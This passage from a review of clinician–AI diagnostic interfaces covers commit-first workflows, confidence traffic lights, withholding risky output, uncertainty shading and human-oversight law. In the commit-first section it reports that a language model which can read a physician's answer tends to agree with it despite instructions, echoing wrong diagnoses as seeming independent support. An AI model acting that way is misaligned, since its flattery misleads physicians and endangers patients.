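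| Share of advice that is wrong | Average, AI first | Average, commit first |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92.3% | 90.2% |
| 10% | 89.5% | 88.3% |
| 30% | 78.5% | 80.9% |

A trial with a strong AI would find that committing first does slight harm, and a trial with many planted errors would find that it helps, although the physicians behave in the same way in both. (In dermatology, Xu and colleagues also found no clear difference in final accuracy between the two orders.)

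Bad advice from the AI sometimes misled physicians in the commit-first group. After they saw its output, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12, or about 8%.

Physicians whose answers the AI could read also received a less independent second opinion. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it could read the physician's answer, and in only 3% when it could not. The researchers had told the model to disregard that answer. Language models tend to agree with their users, so the AI may repeat a physician's wrong diagnosis, and the repetition can look like independent support.

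Designers could avoid this problem by having the model analyse the case alone and hiding its answer until the physician has committed to one. Image software already computes its findings from the scan alone, without the radiologist's opinion. The trial by Everett and colleagues therefore tested a weaker form of the workflow than a hospital could use.

### Traffic lights for doubtful advice

An accuracy cue is meant to make physicians most skeptical of the advice most likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial of one such cue. The researchers had found in an earlier trial that flawed advice lowered the scores of physicians trained to use AI. In the new trial, 72 physicians with similar training diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers had planted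 serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw a cue with two parts. The first was a benchmark figure, ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, which was meant to remind physicians that the model makes mistakes. The second was a percentage and a traffic light for the particular recommendation. According to the trial's registry entry, three language models rated their confidence in each recommendation, and the average set the colour:

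| Average confidence | Signal |
|---|---|
| Below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy | Red |
| Above the benchmark but below 100% | Orange |
| 100% | Green |

The three judge models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, one of which had also produced the advice.

Physicians who saw the cue scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range (the 95% confidence interval) of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested both parts of the cue together, so the benchmark figure might have contributed a lot or nothing. The published summary also combines cases with right and wrong advice, and very different reactions could produce the same average. For example:

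| Physicians' reaction to the cue | Effect when advice is wrong | Effect when advice is right | Average with half of advice wrong | Average with 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt only the wrong advice | +15.2 | 0 | +7.6 | +0.8 |
| Doubt all advice more | +20.2 | −5.0 | +7.6 | −3.7 |

In the second row, a cue that helped in the trial would do harm in a hospital with a more accurate model. Scoring the three flawed cases and the three sound ones separately would show which row is closer to the truth.

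The colour rules also make it fairly likely that correct advice will get a red light, which could lead a physician to reject it. Suppose ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy is 90% and the three models rate a recommendation at 95%, 90% and 82%. The average is 89%, so the light is red, even though the advice has about an 89% chance of being right if the ratings are well calibrated.

An orange or green light on wrong advice is more dangerous, since it may persuade a physician to skip a check. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and that the light is red for 10% of the correct ones. The value of the cue then depends on how many of the wrong ones it catches:

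| Wrong advice with a red light | Share of red lights on wrong advice | Share of other advice that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 of 170 (47%) | 20 of 830 (2.4%) |
| 30% | 30 of 120 (25%) | 70 of 880 (8.0%) |

In the second row, advice without a red light is nearly as likely to be wrong as advice shown without any cue, which would be wrong 10% of the time. A physician who had learned to check less carefully whenever the light wasn't red would miss most of the errors.

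Results in hospitals could be closer to the second row than the trial's were. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so GPT-5.1 was judging mistakes it had not made. A model that misdiagnoses a patient through its own reasoning may well accept the same reasoning when it checks the diagnosis. The other two models could make the same mistake if they were trained on similar text. A trial that used the model's natural errors would be a harder and more realistic test.

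### Withholding the riskiest output

In the knee MRI experiment, each AI diagnosis came with a confidence percentage and a colour to indicate how accurate it was likely to be. The researchers also warned clinicians that low-confidence diagnoses were unreliable. Even so, when the AI's stated confidence was only 25%, clinicians did worse with its diagnosis than without it.

The researchers therefore proposed hiding the AI's diagnosis when it was more likely to mislead clinicians than to help them. Their network gave each scan a number between 0 and 1, with higher numbers meaning that a ruptured ligament was more likely. For each value, they used the clinicians' answers to estimate the chance that the AI would lead a clinician to correct a wrong answer and the chance that it would lead them to change a right answer to a wrong one. The second chance was higher between about 0.10 and 0.88, so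 clinicians would see no AI diagnosis for the 16 of 200 scans in that range.

| Over 8,000 readings | All output shown | Risky output withheld | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers spoiled by the AI | 132 | 77 | −41.7% |
| Wrong answers corrected by the AI | 833 | 806 | −3.2% |
| All remaining errors | 290 | 265 | −8.6% |

The estimated 41.7% fall in automation bias is much larger than the benefit to patients. Withholding the output would prevent 55 new errors but also 27 corrections, and most of the clinicians' other errors would remain. Overall accuracy would rise from 96.4% to 96.7%. Withholding it is still attractive because clinicians would lose very little correct advice.

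However, no clinician read scans under this rule. The researchers simulated it by replacing the assisted answers for those 16 scans with the answers the same clinicians had given without AI. They also used the same readings to choose the range and to estimate its benefit, which tends to make the benefit look larger than it would be on new scans. The best range also differed between groups, from 0.03 to 0.79 for sports medicine specialists and from 0.13 to 0.89 for orthopaedic doctors without that training. A hospital with different patients and staff would need to find its own range.

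The simulation also leaves out how clinicians react when no AI diagnosis is shown. A hurried doctor might assume that the software found nothing, which would lead to errors of omission. Designers could prevent this with a notice such as "No AI result: read this scan unaided". Clinicians might then recognise these as hard cases and study them more closely, so the real benefit could be larger than the estimate. The rule does not address the AI's confident mistakes, which caused the 77 spoiled answers that remain.

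Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, argues that models should decline to answer when they are uncertain. In one of his examples, a model assigns a bone marrow cell a 52% probability of being a plasma cell and a 48% probability of being a precursor of another kind. A display that reads "plasma cell" hides how close the decision was, and a diagnosis of cancer may depend on counting such cells. Gitau would have the model pass the cell to an expert. That works in a pathology laboratory, but a general physician working alone may have no expert to consult, and would have only their own judgement if the model declined to answer.

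### Keeping or deleting the AI's opinion

Some interface changes affect what happens to the AI's output after the clinician sees it. Watts, an imaging manager who founded an AI company, describes a 2023 pilot study by Bernstein and colleagues on finding lung cancer in chest X-rays. The researchers told some radiologists that the AI's findings would stay in the patient's record even if they disagreed, and told others that the system would delete any finding they rejected. The AI's wrong findings influenced the second group less.

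Watts suggests that a permanent record makes disagreement feel risky, since a lawyer could later ask why the radiologist ignored the computer. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study likewise said they felt legally obliged to follow up marks they doubted. But the same worry might stop a radiologist from dismissing a correct finding too quickly. Deleting rejected findings could therefore increase under-reliance, but Watts gives results only for wrong findings.

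Deleting the AI findings that radiologists overrule also removes information that may be needed later. If a patient's cancer is discovered two years later, the record would not show that the AI had flagged it and the radiologist had overruled it. The hospital would also lose the disagreements it needs to find out whether the AI or the radiologist is usually right. It could keep them in a separate log for monitoring, but radiologists who knew that a court could obtain the log might behave as if the findings were in the patient's record.

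The same study compared findings with and without a box around the suspicious area. According to Watts, boxes improved radiologists' performance both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. He suggests, plausibly, that a box makes it easier to dismiss a harmless blood vessel because it shows exactly what the software mistook for a nodule. If the warning covers the whole upper lobe, the radiologist is left searching for a nodule that isn't there.

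Watts's conclusion that a mistaken AI with a box "made the human radiologist better" is misleading, because a box can limit the damage from a wrong finding and still leave the radiologist performing worse than with no AI. The benefit of boxes also varies across studies. In the experiment Duboust described, boxes were no better than similar cases at helping physicians reject wrong advice.

### Uncertainty, source slices and staged disclosure

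Designers have fewer results to draw on for 3D models and dashboards. One proposal for 3D models is uncertainty shading, which would show which parts of the surface are doubtful. For example, the software could draw a solid inner surface around the voxels that are at least 90% likely to belong to an artery, and a translucent outer surface around those at least 10% likely. The two surfaces would almost touch where the scan was sharp and be farther apart where it was blurred.

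In the earlier example of an artery 2 mm wide, the inner surface might measure 1.5 mm across and the outer one 2.5 mm. The pressure fraction beyond the narrowing could then range from 0.74 to 0.96. Printing that range beside the colour would give a physician more information than the shading alone. Because the range includes values on both sides of 0.80, the physician would see that the scan isn't precise enough to show whether the narrowing matters. A dashboard could similarly show a sepsis score of 34 as a band from 20 to 50.

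Shading would show only the uncertainty the software can calculate. Gitau notes that neural networks for medical images tend to be overconfident, which would make the gap between the surfaces too narrow. Calcium can shift both surfaces inwards, and a missing branch leaves nothing to shade. Shading could also make physicians less likely to use correct results. If the software's best estimate of 0.90 is right, a physician who focuses on the lower end of the range may order an unnecessary invasive test.

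Shading a 3D model in this way appears to be untested in clinicians as a remedy for over-reliance. The closest results are discouraging. Confidence colours did not prevent the errors in the knee MRI experiment, and adding the AI's confidence to an ordinary explanation made no significant difference in the study by Buçinca and colleagues. Both displays put the uncertainty in a separate number or message, though, and a frayed edge at the uncertain spot might be harder to overlook.

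Links to source slices would let a physician click on a point in the model and open the original CT slice there, with the software's outline drawn on it. On a dashboard, clicking on the creatinine bar could open earlier creatinine results and the note about dialysis. The purpose is to lower verification cost. Suppose a link cuts a check from four minutes to half a minute, and take the same 1% chance of error and 1,000 minutes of avoidable harm as in the sepsis example:

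| User | Chance of spotting the error | Expected gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 60% | 6 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| General physician | 3% | 0.3 minutes | 0.5 minutes |

The link to the slice makes checking clearly worthwhile for a radiologist, but not for a general physician who can't read the slice. It might even do harm if looking at the slice made the physician more confident. When the software's results are correct, a link should mostly help, because a specialist can confirm them quickly. It is less useful for omissions, because nobody can click on a branch that the software left out.

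No one appears to have tested whether such links change how often clinicians accept wrong 3D models, either. The most similar experiments used boxes on X-rays, which also direct the reader to the evidence, and had conflicting results.

Staged disclosure means revealing the AI's output in steps. A cardiologist might see the CT scan first, then the model's version of the anatomy, and only then the coloured pressure values. A dashboard might show one score and its main reason for each patient and reveal the rest only on a click, which would also reduce crowding.

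Researchers have tested parts of the idea of showing AI output in stages. The commit-first experiments varied whether clinicians saw the AI's output early or late. Showing only part of the output first can mislead, as heatmaps did when Rainey and colleagues showed them before the AI's verdict. In the meal experiment, lay users who had to click to see the AI's suggestion were among those who better resisted wrong advice. But a busy clinician who never clicks also misses correct advice. Staging a whole 3D model or ward dashboard appears to be untested in clinicians, and designers would have to decide what belongs on the first screen, since information such as a patient's dialysis note would do little good on the third.

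### Independent review and human oversight in law

US law gives developers a reason to let clinicians check their software's advice. Under a 2016 amendment to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software that gives recommendations to health professionals is not a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on it. Another is that the software does not analyse medical images. Software that produces heatmaps, boxes or 3D models from scans therefore remains under FDA regulation even if clinicians can review the basis for its output, while some software that works from written records can be exempt.

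In its guidance on these conditions, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (revised January 2026), the FDA asks developers to describe the software's method and supporting data in plain language. Under the revision, the agency no longer intends to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

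The legal test is whether a professional could check the advice, not whether they will. The medical students in the prescribing experiment and the trained physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues could all consult other references, but wrong advice still lowered their performance. A plain-language account of a model's logic may also be enough for a specialist to review the result but not for a non-specialist to judge it.

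The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which, as Gitau notes, include diagnostic AI. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it (which the article calls automation bias), interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. The article doesn't prescribe a particular interface, such as a commit-first workflow or a traffic-light display.

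These duties do not yet apply. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review. The later date applies to AI in products that already need safety certification, which should include most diagnostic devices.

A developer could comply with the wording of Article 14 by adding an override button and a paragraph about automation bias to the manual. But the knee MRI experiment showed that warning clinicians about the bias gives them little protection on its own. Gitau suggests also making disagreement easy and requiring clinicians to document that they have confirmed a recommendation before it enters the record. The first change makes wrong advice easier to reject, but also correct advice. The second could become a formality, especially on a ward where clinicians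 already dismiss alerts all day.

### How mock jurors judged the radiologist

Concern about malpractice liability may partly determine which workflow clinicians choose. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 experiment by Bernstein, Bruno and colleagues in which mock jurors read about a hypothetical malpractice case. The radiologist had missed an abnormality that the AI detected. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result available, and in the other, first without the AI and then again with it. About 75% of the jurors faulted the radiologist who read once, and 53% faulted the one who read twice.

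The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports 282 participants. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 22-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 11 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In both versions, the radiologist overruled the same correct finding and the patient suffered the same harm, so the jurors apparently gave the radiologist credit for the care taken over the decision.

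This gives radiologists a legal reason to commit first, whether or not doing so improves their diagnoses. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports that the researchers expect a second reading to reduce anchoring and automation bias, though only in theory, and that it may take longer. The veterinary radiologists who committed first were no slower, but they also rarely changed their minds. A second reading that takes seconds and never changes the answer could protect the radiologist in court without helping the patient.

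Lower liability might still help patients indirectly. A radiologist who fears blame for overruling the AI may order tests to follow up on AI marks that are plainly false, and a workflow that makes considered disagreement easier to defend could reduce such tests. An earlier experiment by the same researchers suggested that telling jurors the AI's error rate can also reduce blame.

Mock jurors who read a short summary may not decide as real jurors would after days of testimony. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody yet knows whether having the radiologist read twice, first without the AI, would reduce blame when the AI also misses the abnormality. The radiologist would then have followed wrong advice instead of rejecting correct advice. Jurors might be more forgiving because the computer made the same mistake, or less forgiving because the radiologist could have found the abnormality on the first reading,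 without the AI's help.
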